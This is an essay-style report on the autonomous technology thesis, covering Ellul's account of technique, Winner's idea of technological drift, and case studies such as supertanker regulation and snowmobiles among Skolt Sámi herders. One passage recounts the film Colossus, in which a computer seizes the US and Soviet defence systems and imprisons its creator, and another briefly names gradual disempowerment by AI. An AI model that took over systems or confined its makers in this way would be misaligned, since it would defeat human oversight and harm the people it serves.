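# Autonomous Technology and Loss of Control Without a Controller

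## What it means for no one to be in control

The autonomous technology thesis is the claim that technical systems develop and act in ways that human choice does not effectively direct. It belongs to the philosophy of technology and to political theory, and the French sociologist Jacques Ellul and the American political theorist Langdon Winner did the most to develop it. Ellul's *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954) was published in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. Winner started from that book in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and sorted through reports, from the early nineteenth century onward, that technology had escaped human direction.

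One of Winner's examples is a hypothetical shipwreck in which a badly built supertanker breaks up on the shoals and spills oil over the beaches. Some of the decisions behind such a wreck are easy to find. Aristotle Onassis, the Greek shipowner, decided to build a fleet of supertankers. Designers and builders settled the physical form of the ships and the way crews would work on board. Decades of technical and social change had produced the kind of corporation Onassis ran and the political conditions under which his ships sailed. Although people chose many of the parts of this arrangement, it is hard to name anyone who chose it as a whole.

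Winner supports this by remarking that none of us remembers being consulted. But that shows only that the public did not choose. Onassis could still have chosen on the public's behalf, and Winner himself grants that a few people make choices that bind the many. He also claims that even those few did not choose the overall result, because a long series of partial adaptations added up to something no one had planned. The two claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

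### Three ways to lose control

For Winner, to control something is either to exercise a dominating influence over it or to hold it in restraint. People complain that a thing is out of control only if they expected someone to control it. In the case of technology, he traces this expectation to the ordinary beliefs that people understand what they have made, that it stays under their command, and that a tool is neutral, so the good or harm it does depends on the user. If the belief about command is false in some case, that still leaves open where the control went.

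Control may have passed to other people. In Winner's reading of Karl Marx, the worker faces the factory as an alien and even monstrous power, but the capitalist uses that power for his own ends, so control has not disappeared but is held by a small class. Seymour Melman, a critic of the American arms economy whom Winner quotes, made the point more generally: "Men may be captives, but only of other men."

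Control may instead have gone to an artificial agent with its own aims. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, which Winner describes, a computer takes over the defence systems of the United States and the Soviet Union and locks up the scientist who built it. The political theorist George Kateb scoffed at the idea of machines developing a will and changing places with their makers. His scorn may be fair to the film, but it doesn't refute the autonomous technology thesis, which can be true even if no machine ever develops a will.

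Control may also have gone to no one. In loss of control without a controller, people no longer steer an outcome, and no other agent steers it either. Winner finds this view in Ellul and in the philosopher Herbert Marcuse. On their account, an elite may well sit at the top of a technical system and benefit from it, but that doesn't show that the elite controls it. Winner illustrates the view with Edgar Allan Poe, who went to see a chess-playing automaton in 1835 and correctly worked out that a man was hidden inside. Winner suggests that if Poe repeated the investigation today, he would probably find the box empty. A similar, more recent idea is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces their participation.

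How people can respond to a loss of control depends on which of these has happened. A ruling class can lose an election or its property, and engineers may be able to switch a machine off, but if nobody is in control, there is nobody to remove. Melman disliked the idea because he thought that people who believe themselves in the grip of a weapons system will stop looking for the officials who run it. The idea can also be used as an excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's minister of armaments, offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the regime's crimes. Winner rejects Speer's plea and admits that the idea has dangers, including a history of association with antimodern and even fascist philosophies. He pursues it anyway because he thinks the more usual ways of talking about politics and technology overlook important questions.

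### From "who governs?" to "what governs?"

Discussions of politics usually start from the question "who governs?". Winner observes that liberal social scientists and Marxists disagree about the answer but agree on the question, so they look for people and groups in positions of power and compare their influence. Anyone who searches this way will always find somebody, because there is always an owner, a minister or a board of directors with more influence than the rest. They therefore cannot discover that no one is in control, even where that is true.

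Winner instead asks "what governs?", meaning whether constraints, requirements or imperatives effectively settle how an advanced technological society runs, whatever the character of the people nominally in power. For the supertanker, "who governs?" leads to Onassis, while "what governs?" might lead to the cost of moving a barrel of oil, the depth of the harbours, the terms of insurance and the law of the sea. The change of question also affects how to judge older predictions of technocracy, or rule by technical experts. *Reframing Technocracy*, a commentary on the book from the blog The Frailest Thing, points out that engineers and scientists never displaced the politicians as the theorists and science-fiction writers of technocracy imagined. That counts against a prediction about who would rule, but leaves open whether the politicians who stayed in office had much room to do anything except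 what the technical systems required.

This question is biased too. Every action takes place under constraints, so someone who looks for constraints will find them as reliably as someone who looks for a boss will find one. A shipowner who says that costs forced him to build cheaply is describing a constraint, but he is also revealing that he preferred the profit to a stronger hull. The inquirer needs a test to distinguish a requirement that would bind anyone from an excuse that suits the person who offers it.

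Loss of control is often confused with technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that this development shapes society. Weaker versions, which critics from the 1960s onward were careful to distinguish, claim only part of this. Winner reduces the strong claim about society to two hypotheses: that the technical base of a society is the fundamental condition affecting all its patterns of life, and that changes in technology are the most important single source of social change. He adds that very few thinkers hold this without qualification. Neither hypothesis, as he words them, implies that technology is out of control. A planning ministry could in principle select every machine in the country, and both hypotheses might still be true of the resulting society.

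An unintended consequence is an effect of deliberate action that nobody who acted was aiming for. It need not be surprising or bad. A doctor who prescribes a painkiller may know its side effects without intending them. Winner distinguishes physical cases, such as a chemical that someone dumps in a brook and that harms wildlife downstream, from social ones, such as automation that leads to unemployment. Neither kind is by itself a loss of control, which begins when people know about the effect and still cannot change it. If whoever dumped the chemical learns about the harm and stops, the ordinary means of correction have worked, though late.

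### Precursors

The idea that human action can produce an order nobody designed is much older than Ellul. Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, wrote that the division of labour in early manufacture found its best form by experience, "as it were behind the backs of the actors". In the same chapter he contrasted the workshop, where the capitalist has undisputed authority, with the wider economy, where independent producers acknowledge no authority except competition. His collaborator Engels gave the idea its most general form in *Marx-Engels Correspondence 1890*, writing that many individual wills obstruct one another and "what emerges is something that no one willed". He added that each will still counts, since each contributes to the result. The German sociologist Max Weber offered an organisational version in *Bureaucracy*, which treats administration by impersonal rules and procedures as something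 that spreads far beyond the state. He also remarked, in the translation in Oregon State University's *Bureaucracy*, that an office tends to continue after it has fulfilled its task. The American economist Thorstein Veblen called the whole interlocking routine of modern industry the "machine process", and argued that daily work within it changes how people think, whatever their employers intend. None of this is yet the autonomous technology thesis. Marx in particular still saw a master in control, and he expected that freely associated producers would one day regulate production by a settled plan.

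### Four questions

The four questions below are this report's own test for deciding when no one is in control any longer, and it applies them to every account that follows. Neither Ellul nor Winner offers a checklist for this.

1. Did anyone choose the outcome?
2. Does anyone steer it now?
3. Would it change if other people held office?
4. Can people reverse it at a tolerable cost?

The four questions can have different answers in the same case, which is why all four are needed. Nobody chose the footpath that walkers have worn across a field, but the farmer can fence it off. A government can start a war deliberately and then find that it cannot stop it. The question about other office-holders is close to Winner's own and is meant to test for excuses. It works only if the imagined replacements have different interests. If one shipowner replaces another and nothing changes, a Marxist will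 say, with some justification, that this shows only what shipowners as a class want.

Nobody chose the wreck of the supertanker, but several people chose parts of the risk. Onassis chose the fleet, and other people chose the hulls and the working arrangements. Winner stipulates that the ship was badly built, and someone who builds a ship badly to save money chooses a higher chance of a spill, though not the spill itself.

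Public authorities now steer the tanker trade as a whole to some extent, and most of the evidence for this dates from after Winner's book. The Conversation's *Sanchi oil tanker disaster* (2018) reports that the loss of the Amoco Cadiz in 1978 led to a requirement that tankers of 10,000 gross register tons and above have at least two identical power units to operate the rudder. It also reports that after the wreck of the Prestige, the European Union closed its ports to single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil, which brought it into line with restrictions that the United States had introduced after the Exxon Valdez disaster of 1989. Each of these rules was a response to a particular wreck, and none of them deals with how much oil the world ships.

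The same article attributes about 80% of maritime accidents directly or indirectly to human error. This figure concerns what set off the accidents, so it doesn't refute Winner by answering "who governs?" An investigation can find that a person at the helm made a mistake without identifying who decided how much oil would travel past a given coast in one hull, or whether the crew would be rested and well trained. The crew has very little say over how the trade is run.

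Whether other people in office would have made a difference is harder to judge, because we cannot observe what they would have done. A different owner who had to compete for the same cargoes might well have ordered similar ships, but that is a guess about competition, and Winner offers no evidence for it in this passage. There is slightly more evidence about government. American and European authorities, with different people in charge and more than a decade apart, adopted similar restrictions on single-hull tankers, in each case after a disaster. This could mean that the disasters left officials little choice about the rules. It could equally mean that officials have real power over ship design and used it sensibly once the public was angry enough. Because the tanker example fits both readings, it is weaker support for a loss of control without a controller than it first appears.

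Whether something can be reversed, and at what expense, depends on what one wants to reverse. Nobody can put the spilled oil back, but the industry could build ships with double hulls and double bottoms, which give an extra layer of protection against leaks, once governments insisted. Giving up moving oil by sea would be far more expensive, because refineries, ports and many household budgets depend on it. Whether a cost is "tolerable" also depends on who is judging it. A cost that an oil importer finds intolerable may seem modest to someone who fishes off the beach where the ship sank.

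## Ellul on technique, 1954–1988

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) trained in law, was a leader in the French Resistance and taught history and sociology at the University of Bordeaux. *Technique and Control* (Elwell, 2026) recounts that Ellul's best-known book reached English readers because the novelist Aldous Huxley recommended it to an American research centre, and that the publisher changed the title because the French word *technique* translates badly. Much of the argument depends on how broadly Ellul defines this word.

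### What counts as technique

Ellul (1964), in *The Technological Society*, defines technique as all the methods, in any area of human life, that people have "rationally arrived at" and that are as efficient as the knowledge of their time allows. Machines and filing systems are both examples of technique. Ellul distinguishes the technical operation, any work done by some method, from the technical phenomenon. A farmer who sharpens a scythe the way his father did performs a technical operation. The technical phenomenon begins when someone deliberately compares ways of sharpening scythes, measures the results and looks for the one best way.

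This is why the concept covers advertising and teaching. An agency that prints two versions of an advertisement and keeps the one that sells more is choosing by measured results, as an engineer does when comparing two pumps. A school that picks a reading method by test scores does the same. Ellul calls such methods "human techniques" because they work on people instead of materials, and he includes vocational guidance, propaganda, sport and medicine. Elwell equates technique with what Max Weber called rationalization, the growing dominance of goal-directed calculation over custom, values and feeling. On this reading, technique has three parts (physical technology, organisation and a habit of mind), and Elwell thinks Ellul is the only modern sociologist to have analysed all three together.

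Ellul's concept of technique is so wide that some cases fit its definition poorly. In his chapter on human techniques, he describes a man who comes home from work with tired nerves and goes to the cinema to forget himself. Ellul writes that propaganda is calculated, whereas amusement is spontaneous and answers a need of the crowd. But he calls amusement a technique as well, even though his definition requires methods "rationally arrived at". Perhaps the studio calculates how to meet the audience's need, but that reading still stretches the definition.

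### Rationality and artificiality

Ellul regards these two characteristics of modern technique as obvious and discusses them only briefly. Rationality means that a procedure replaces spontaneous or personal judgement. Someone divides a task into steps, writes down a standard for each step and checks the output against a norm, so that the work no longer depends on who does it. Hospital checklists and tax forms work this way.

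Artificiality means that technique replaces the natural environment with a man-made one. Ellul's example is the modern city, which no longer has day or night, heat or cold. He grants that people have escaped something, but he thinks they have exchanged one necessity for another. A household with electric heating no longer has to cut wood before winter, but it has to pay the bill and depends on a power station that nobody in the house could repair.

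### Automatism of technical choice

Automatism of technical choice is Ellul's claim that once people compare methods by efficiency, the comparison determines the choice and the person only records it. He likens this to arithmetic, where nobody decides whether four is greater than three. He also cites surgery, where in his view a previously impossible operation is no longer a matter of choice once it becomes feasible.

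Joining separate electricity networks shows how this is supposed to work. Suppose two neighbouring towns each need up to 100 megawatts at their busiest hour, and each keeps a spare 20-megawatt generator in case of a breakdown. Separately, they need 240 megawatts of generating capacity. But one town is busiest in the morning, when its factories start, and the other in the evening, when people cook, so together they never need more than 160 megawatts at once. They can also share one spare generator, because two breakdowns on the same day are unlikely. A joint network therefore needs 180 megawatts, a quarter less.

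The councils start by agreeing on a measure, say the cost of reliable power. The joint network does better on that measure, and no councillor's taste or party can alter the figures. A third town that prefers to stay independent has to pay for its own spare generator, so its electricity costs more. A factory that uses a lot of power may then move away, which leaves fewer customers to carry the fixed costs and pushes the price up again. In Ellul's general version of this dilemma, anyone who keeps to a traditional or personal method will lose to competitors who use the efficient one, and adopting the efficient method in order to win means giving up the freedom to choose.

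In this example, the result would probably be the same if other people held office, because a socialist council and a private company would both want to save the 60 megawatts. That supports Ellul's view. But the comparison settles the matter only for people who have already accepted the measure and put it first. A council that cared more about keeping its power station under local control could refuse without making any mistake in arithmetic, provided it could bear the cost.

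Most of Texas has done roughly this. Its utilities have kept their network largely separate from the rest of the United States for decades to avoid federal regulation. When millions of Texans lost power in the winter storm of February 2021, the few lines to neighbouring networks could bring in little help, though those networks were short of power too. Political preference did outweigh the benefits of connection here. But the Texan utilities joined up with one another long ago, and a network the size of Texas already gets most of the savings. A single town that tried the same thing would suffer much more. So automatism looks like a matter of degree, and it gets stronger as the harm from refusing grows.

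Ellul acknowledges that people sometimes hold back efficient methods, as when a capitalist suppresses an invention that would make his existing equipment worthless. He agrees with communist critics who complained about this. But he treats such suppression as a restraint on automatism and expects it to fail. Later critics went further and argued that what counts as efficient already depends on social choices.

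### Self-augmentation and its two laws

Self-augmentation is Ellul's term for how new methods arise, whereas automatism concerns selection among existing ones. He claims that technique now grows almost without decisive human intervention. Inventors are still needed, but thousands of technicians each make small improvements, most of them anonymous, and the sum depends very little on any one of them. An advance in one field also opens the way in others, as the internal combustion engine did for both the car and the submarine. New methods also create problems that only further methods seem able to solve. Cars, for example, cause traffic jams, which lead cities to hire traffic engineers.

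Ellul derives two laws from this, though neither follows as directly as he suggests. The first is that technical progress in a given civilisation is irreversible, and the second is that it tends to proceed by geometric rather than arithmetic progression.

The argument for irreversibility is that a method stays available once people know it, and that others soon build on it. But people can leave an available method unused. Airlines retired Concorde in 2003, and no scheduled supersonic service has replaced it. Ellul could answer that Concorde lost on cost, so its retirement was itself an example of automatism. He would have more trouble with Germany, which shut its last three nuclear power stations in April 2023 after decades of political dispute, though they were still producing electricity. If the law is about particular techniques, such cases count against it. It may instead mean that no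 modern society abandons the general search for more efficient means, which is more plausible but much vaguer. The phrase "in a given civilisation" also makes the law harder to refute, because it excludes losses like those that followed the fall of Rome.

The argument for geometric growth is that more techniques make more combinations possible. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. In general, *n* techniques form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of *n*, which is slower than a geometric progression. The number of groups of any size does grow geometrically, because each added technique doubles it. Ten techniques allow 1,024 groups and twenty allow over a million, counting single techniques and the empty group. Most of these combinations are worthless, though, and somebody has to find the useful ones.

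Growth is geometric in the strict sense only if the stock rises by a constant proportion in each period:

*N*(*t*) = *N*(0) × (1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *N* is the number of techniques in use and *r* is the rate of growth. For *r* to stay constant, the average technique must keep producing the same number of useful successors, however many techniques exist. If good combinations become harder to find, *r* falls and growth slows. Ellul doesn't measure *r*, and it isn't clear how one would count techniques. His mechanism makes acceleration possible but doesn't establish it as a law.

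### Monism and universalism

Ellul uses "monism" to mean that all techniques, however different they look, form a single whole with common features, so people cannot keep the good parts and discard the bad. One of his examples is the police. To be sure of catching criminals, a police force has to know something about everybody, since it cannot tell in advance who will commit a crime. Better police work therefore requires more complete supervision, and he believes this ends with a whole nation under guard, without any malicious decision by a government.

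The Dutch population register gives some support to Ellul's claim that efficient policing must end in total supervision. Dutch officials had built an unusually thorough register for ordinary administration, and after 1940 it helped the German occupiers find Jews. But this shows only that a technique cannot be relied on to stay with its original use. Ellul also gives too little weight to courts and laws, which in many countries limit what the police may collect.

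Ellul also claims that techniques necessarily link together, and he illustrates this with the English textile industry. After John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733, weavers worked faster and needed more yarn than hand spinners could supply. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny soon produced more yarn than the weavers could use, and Edmund Cartwright built a power loom to use up the surplus. Larger factories then needed better commerce, finance and transport. They also drew workers into crowded towns where, according to Ellul, people needed organised amusement to make life bearable.

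This account explains convincingly how one solution creates the next problem, but it fits the dates less well. Hargreaves built the jenny in the 1760s, about thirty years after the shuttle. The shortage of yarn gave people a reason to look for a machine, but it did not guarantee that they would find one or determine what kind it would be. The links at the end of the chain are also looser, because crowded towns do not depend on cinemas the way power looms depend on yarn.

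Universalism has a geographical side and a qualitative one. Geographically, technique spreads through trade and war. A country that faces a modern army needs one of its own, and then it needs the railways, engineers and schools that sustain it. Within a few decades of the arrival of American warships in 1853, for example, Japan's new government had introduced conscription, compulsory schooling and railways. Qualitatively, technique enters one area of life after another. Sport began as play, but a coach who times every lap and prescribes the athlete's diet, sleep and stride applies factory methods to it. Ellul adds that communist and non-communist attempts to subordinate technique to human purposes are equally hopeless.

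### Autonomy

The thesis takes its name from the characteristic Ellul calls autonomy. He means that technique develops by its own standards and that politics, economics and morality do not direct it from outside. He doesn't mean that it is free of physical laws or that it could continue without people.

In politics, Ellul argues, this happens through expert advice. A minister deciding about a dam or a currency relies on specialists, who have usually reduced the options to one that is technically sound by the time the file arrives. The minister may still refuse it, but must then defend a choice that the experts consider wrong. In morality, it happens because different people ask the technical and moral questions. A weapons designer asks whether the device will work and leaves others to ask whether anyone should build it, which they often do only after it exists. Ellul compares the individual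 worker to a coin-shaped slug that starts a slot machine but takes no part in its operation.

The closing chapter of *The Technological Society* extends this to the purposes that technique is supposed to serve. It was once easy to say that machines were for comfort, health and a higher standard of living. But Ellul points to people who gave up comfort for a more advanced technique: the scientists who lived isolated in the desert at Los Alamos because their experiments were dangerous, and would-be astronauts in uncomfortable training camps. Comment's *Jacques Ellul and Technology's Trade-off* traces the same concern to *Presence of the Kingdom*, one of Ellul's religious books, which describes how means turn into ends that justify themselves. The two cases are rather weak evidence, though, because astronauts are volunteers, and a person who puts up with hardship for an ambitious project may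 have a clear purpose.

Ellul's treatment of proposed remedies is stronger. One proposal was to build devices, including "thinking machines", to help people manage the ones they already had. Ellul calls these techniques of the second degree, which add to the technical environment they are meant to control. Another proposal was to restore human ends by studying human needs scientifically, but such a study can use only needs that someone can express in numbers. A planner can count hospital beds per thousand residents, but it is much harder to measure whether a neighbourhood feels like home, so the plan will probably ignore that even if the planner cares about it a great deal.

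### *The Technological System* and *The Technological Bluff*

More than twenty years later, in *The Technological System* (1977, English 1980), Ellul described technique as a system as well as a set of methods with common characteristics. By a system he meant a set of elements that combine more readily with each other than with anything outside, and that are so closely connected that a change in one affects all the others. He thought the computer had made technique a system by joining previously separate networks, such as banking, transport and telephones, through the exchange of information.

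He also rearranged the characteristics. The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* lists them as autonomy, unity, universality and totalization, the tendency of the system to take in every part of life. Ellul moved self-augmentation and automatism to a separate part of the book, about how technique progresses. *Ellul and Technique* also draws the moral conclusion that if each technique makes sense only within the whole, learning to use a particular device well doesn't achieve much, and people would have to change their habits and values altogether.

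The most important addition is the argument that the system lacks feedback. In a thermostat, feedback means that when a room gets too hot, the heat itself causes the heating to switch off. In 1964 Ellul had quoted the French writer Pierre de Latil on machines whose errors bring about their own correction. By 1977 he argued that the technical system as a whole can't do this, because it compensates for the damage it causes without changing course. When cars pollute a city, engineers design filters and doctors develop treatments for asthma. Both groups add new techniques without reconsidering whether there should be so many cars.

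Ellul's claim that the technical system has no feedback of its own bears directly on whether anyone steers the outcome now, and it is more precise than anything in the earlier book. Leaded petrol is a fairly direct counterexample. From the 1970s onward, after doctors and scientists had shown the harm, governments made oil companies take the lead out of petrol, which removed the pollutant at its source. Ellul could say that this correction came from politics, outside the technical system. That would save his claim about the system but weaken the conclusion he wants to draw from it, because a system without its own feedback can still be under control if the society around it supplies the feedback. He doubted that society could, because people who have grown up within the system judge it by technical standards. The lead case suggests that technical standards are sometimes enough. Reducing the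 number of cars would be a better test of his view, and governments have a much poorer record on that.

*The Technological Bluff* (1988, English 1990) is about how people talk about technique. The bluff is the promise, repeated by experts, advertisers and politicians, that technique can solve every problem, including those it has caused. Ellul responds with four propositions about the ambivalence of technical progress: it always brings losses as well as gains, it raises more and harder problems than it solves, its harmful effects cannot be separated from its good ones, and it has effects that nobody foresees. The second proposition is the boldest and the most doubtful, since it is difficult to name a problem raised by smallpox vaccination that was worse than smallpox.

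In the book, Ellul also says he had thought for a time that small computers might help people to decentralise society. He now judged that this opportunity had passed and that the system had permanently escaped human direction. This is hard to reconcile with a belief in fate, because it implies that the opportunity once existed. He ends by looking at the system's disorder and malfunctions, where he thinks people may still find small openings for freedom.

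Elwell says that both later books add detail to the classic studies but few new insights. Other scholars seem to agree, judging by their citations. *The Technological Society* received 98 citations in 1989, 352 in 2020 and 321 in 2024, while scholars have hardly cited *The Technological Bluff*. Elwell warns that such counts don't mean much, since many of the citations may be passing references to determinism. His verdict on the later books seems too harsh in one respect. In his argument about feedback, Ellul moves from complaining about the pace of technical change to claiming that a mechanism is missing, which can be investigated.

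### What Ellul denied

In a foreword to the revised American edition of *The Technological Society*, Ellul rejects the common reading of him as a fatalist. He had given readers cause for it, writing of the technical world at the start of the closing chapter that "It is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided." The foreword says that he doesn't deny individual action or an inner sphere of freedom, but that his subject is society at the most general level, where individual decisions do not show up. Similarly, an insurer can predict fairly well how many drivers will crash next year without claiming that any one of them has to. Ellul also doesn't think that people are more determined than in the past, only that modern societies constrain them by different means than the custom and taboo of earlier ones.

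In the foreword, Ellul gives three conditions under which his forecast would fail. A general war might destroy so much that no technological society remained. Enough people might become fully aware of the threat to their personal and spiritual lives and resolve to change the course of events. Or God might intervene. Ellul was a Protestant lay theologian and meant the last condition seriously, although he accepted that sociological analysis could not take it into account. He adds that if people give up their responsibilities and simply adapt, what are now only pressures will become inevitable.

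The foreword and the closing chapter are hard to reconcile. If an aroused public could upset the forecast, then it is not vanity to think that someone might check the development. The most charitable reading is that the chapter describes what will happen if people go on as they are, and that the foreword supplies this missing condition. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* defends Ellul along similar lines, calling it unjust and superficial to treat him as a doomsayer when his other writings and his religious commitments show otherwise. That defense is fair to Ellul but less helpful for assessing *The Technological Society* on its own, because its argument leaves almost no room for the awakening that the foreword allows.

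Ellul did not act like a fatalist either. In *Perspectives on Our Age* he says he never refused when the government consulted him as an expert, though he expected little from it. He mentions a commission on violence whose reports were excellent but had no effect.

### Can anyone test the thesis?

Critics often complain that nothing could prove Ellul wrong. He can treat a society's adoption of a new machine as confirmation of automatism, and a company's suppression of that machine as a temporary brake. If someone cites protesting reformers as evidence of freedom, he can reply that technique has absorbed them too, since they organise efficiently and use the techniques of publicity. His definition of technique is so broad that he can call any method that wins the efficient one, and attribute the defeat of a seemingly efficient method to some hidden drawback.

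The three conditions in the foreword do not remove the difficulty of testing Ellul's account. War and divine intervention would stop the process from outside, so we could not learn from either whether he had described it correctly. Public awareness is closer to a test, but Ellul doesn't say how many people would have to be aware, or what evidence would show that they had changed the course of events.

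Defenders can reply that a theory about the direction of whole societies should be judged by its forecasts over several decades, not by single exceptions. Elwell takes this approach. He examines Ellul's predictions over sixty years and concludes that the theory has held up well, pointing to the spread of large organisations and their use of surveillance, data and propaganda. Ellul did make predictions, then, but many of them also follow from Weber's theory of rationalization, or from a theory in which powerful people simply use better tools to get what they want. If large organisations monitor the public more closely than in 1954, that alone does not show whether anybody controls those organisations.

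The complaint is fair to the theory as a whole but less so to its parts, which can be restated as testable claims. If automatism holds, governments with opposed interests will choose the same method when they face the same costs, and hold-outs will give way sooner where the penalty for refusal is higher. A researcher could test this by comparing small independent utilities with large ones in the history of electricity networks. If feedback is absent, authorities will usually respond to technical harm by adding another technique and seldom by reducing the activity that causes it. Lead in petrol is an intermediate case, since governments removed the additive while the number of cars kept growing. Ellul did not set up tests like these. He preferred to accumulate examples and rarely looked for counterexamples.

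### Does technique have a will?

Ellul writes that technique "cannot put up with" intuition, and elsewhere that it requires, excludes and demands. Critics conclude that he treats a set of human activities as a creature with intentions. This would be a serious fault, because a technique with a will would itself be a controller, which would contradict the thesis that control is lost without one.

Autonomies' *Jacques Ellul the necessary revolution* (2023) answers that people build and run the system but are themselves inside it. The essay borrows the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's saying that the inevitable comes about through effort, and adds that the people making this effort see it as the only kind possible. On this view, the engineers who connected the electricity networks worked hard and deliberately, and the explanation doesn't require anything but the engineers to have a will.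 But they lacked, or thought they lacked, another option worth the same effort.

Lovasz (2023), in *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology*, offers a more theoretical way to describe technology as autonomous without giving it a will. Luhmann was a German sociologist who described modern society as a collection of systems, such as law and the economy, each of which continues by referring to its own earlier operations. A court, for example, decides a case by citing previous decisions, and later courts can then cite its decision. Lovasz argues that technology can also be seen as a self-referential system, independent both of human beings and of society's other systems. That independence is hard to reconcile with Ellul's view that technique had entered the economy and the state and changed them from within.

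A simpler check is to rewrite Ellul's sentences with people as their subjects and see whether any meaning is lost. "The network demands a single frequency" becomes "engineers who connect two alternating-current networks out of step will damage the equipment, so they agree on one frequency first." This loses nothing, and most of what he says about automatism can be rewritten the same way. "Technique tolerates no moral judgement" is harder to rewrite. It might mean that engineers ignore moral objections, that their employers dismiss those who raise them, or that a firm with scruples loses its customers to a firm without any. Each claim is about a different group of people and needs its own evidence. Ellul's phrasing allowed him to assert all three without saying which he could support.

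## Winner on drift and the demands of technology, 1977

In the second chapter of *Autonomous Technology*, Winner tries to explain how technical change can escape direction without assuming that technology has a will or a fixed course. He describes two processes. Technological drift is change made up of many intended innovations whose combined results nobody foresaw or chose. The technological imperative is the need to provide all the surrounding conditions a technology requires if it is to work.

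### How drift happens

An engineer, a firm or a household usually judges an innovation on a few narrow grounds, such as whether it does the job and what it costs. Innovations judged separately in this way then affect one another in the same cities, rivers and labour markets, in ways that none of the people judging them had a reason to study. Winner adds that there are almost no means of regulating these combined effects, except in cases of extreme danger or disaster. This can happen even though everyone still controls their own device, just as drivers who are in full control of their cars can still be stuck in a traffic jam.

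Winner thinks "drift" may be a better word than "determinism" because the changes move in several directions at once and nobody can say where they will end. He draws on the economist Robert Heilbroner, who treated determinism as a problem of periods when technical change is rapid and the agencies for guiding it are still rudimentary. This makes drift less fatalistic than Ellul's laws, since a society could in principle build better agencies.

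### The snowmobile in northern Finland

Winner's main example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi of Sevettijärvi, a reindeer-herding community in northern Finland, before and after snowmobiles arrived. (Winner and Pelto use the older name "Lapps".) Most of the villagers of Suenjel had moved to Sevettijärvi after Finland lost their home territory to the Soviet Union in the Second World War (Itkonen 2018, *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi*). In 1951 every Skolt household there still got part of its living from reindeer.

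A Finnish schoolteacher bought the first machine, a Canadian Ski-Doo, in late 1961. Helander-Renvall writes in *Logical Adaptation to Modern Technology* that he used it mainly for fishing trips and hauling wood, but that it interested herders in Kaldoaivi, a neighbouring district. Müller-Wille and Pelto (1971), in *Technological change and its impact in Arctic regions*, count four herders there who had bought snowmobiles by late 1962, all of them wealthy, young and influential in the local herding association. Helander-Renvall adds that the district paid for two machines for herders to experiment with, so adoption began partly as a collective decision.

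The herders had good reasons to try the snowmobile. Men with sleds and skis had to stay out with the animals for several weeks at a time. With snowmobiles, eight to ten drivers could search about 2,000 square kilometres for scattered groups of reindeer, leave the animals unguarded on a ridge overnight and drive 30 to 60 kilometres home to sleep. They repeated this until they had 1,000 to 1,500 animals, then drove the herd to a corral. The machines worked well in the open hills of Kaldoaivi, but in the forests further south, where the Skolts herded, people still needed dogs and men on skis as well.

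Early in 1963, herders in the Muddusjärvi district had trouble gathering their reindeer and hired men and snowmobiles from Kaldoaivi. They then bought snowmobiles of their own. Helander-Renvall reports 60 snowmobiles in the northern districts by the winter of 1963–64 and 335 a couple of years later. The last man to travel by reindeer sled in Utsjoki, the parish that includes Kaldoaivi, was 70 years old. He still used his sled in the winter of 1966–67, but later bought a snowmobile too.

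Herding also changed. Winner writes that the Skolts could now do the annual roundup in a single operation. In Kaldoaivi, however, the number of roundups rose from one or two a season to six in 1968–69, when about 40 snowmobiles gathered 5,110 reindeer and the owners sold 1,750 of them. In both places, herders stopped spending the winter close to their animals. According to Winner, tame reindeer went back to the wild, and after that herders could collect them only with an organised snowmobile drive.

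Winner also says that the herds shrank sharply, and he suggests that the stampedes may have strained pregnant females. That is only one possible cause. Families short of cash sold animals to pay for their machines, and Helander-Renvall, following Pelto, reports that mechanised herding raised the rate of slaughter. The snowmobile does not explain the whole decline. Weather also mattered, at least in Kaldoaivi, where Müller-Wille and Pelto report that several hundred reindeer starved in the spring of 1968.

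The evidence on inequality is better, though incomplete. A snowmobile cost between $1,000 and $1,400 in 1969, and running it took more cash every winter. More frequent roundups, refrigerated trucks and rising meat prices brought new income, but Müller-Wille and Pelto found that any gains from mechanisation went to the rather small group who could afford machines. Other herders had to take on a heavy financial burden or give up herding. Müller-Wille and Pelto's article gives no household incomes, so it can't show how wide the gap became. Winner describes Skolts who became wage labourers or "unemployed", a condition new to their culture, while the more successful families acquired washing machines, telephones and chain saws.

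He concludes that a highly egalitarian society became hierarchical almost overnight. Müller-Wille and Pelto write more cautiously of an "apparent increase" in stratification. The first buyers in Kaldoaivi were already richer than their neighbours, so the machines widened an existing gap.

Itkonen's later figures show how concentrated herding became. By 2002 only a quarter of the 220 Skolts in Sevettijärvi were involved in herding. Of the 41 active herding households, two owned more than 400 reindeer each, while 18 owned fewer than 80. But Itkonen also gives a cause besides machinery, and this one was not drift, because officials chose it. After Finland joined the European Union in 1995, the state began to subsidise larger herds and gave nothing to owners with fewer than 80 animals, in order to concentrate ownership. Shortly after the policy began, 85% of the herders in Sevettijärvi objected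 to it.

### What the herders chose

The first snowmobile buyers chose faster gathering and shorter absences from home, and they got both. Later buyers also chose, but from worse options, because a man on skis found it harder and harder to take part once his neighbours had organised the roundups around snowmobiles. Nobody chose for the poorest families to leave herding or for the animals to become wild.

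Pelto thought the evidence was strong that a new device had changed work and household life extensively. But he also found that physical and psychological differences between people affected how each person adapted, so he rejected both of the usual explanations, "techno-economic determinism" and culture alone. Helander-Renvall puts more weight on the herders' own role. They tested the machines, compared results between districts and used their knowledge of snow and terrain to decide where to drive. She also reports enormous social pressure to buy the machines.

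Winner draws from Pelto's study a distinction between a real choice and an adaptive response to conditions that other people's choices have created. The boundary isn't sharp, but a rough test is whether someone would still have bought the machine if nobody else had. The first four herders plainly would have. The old man with the sled probably would not have, though he may have bought one just because he was tired of the cold.

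### "Not not intended"

Winner thinks that some results of any innovation can't be foreseen, but many can. His example is the rising noise of cities, which people could have predicted and limited before it damaged anyone's hearing. To explain why nobody did, he says that unintended consequences are "not not intended", meaning that the original plan seldom contained anything to prevent them. For example, a company may make a louder motorcycle without aiming for noise or trying to prevent it.

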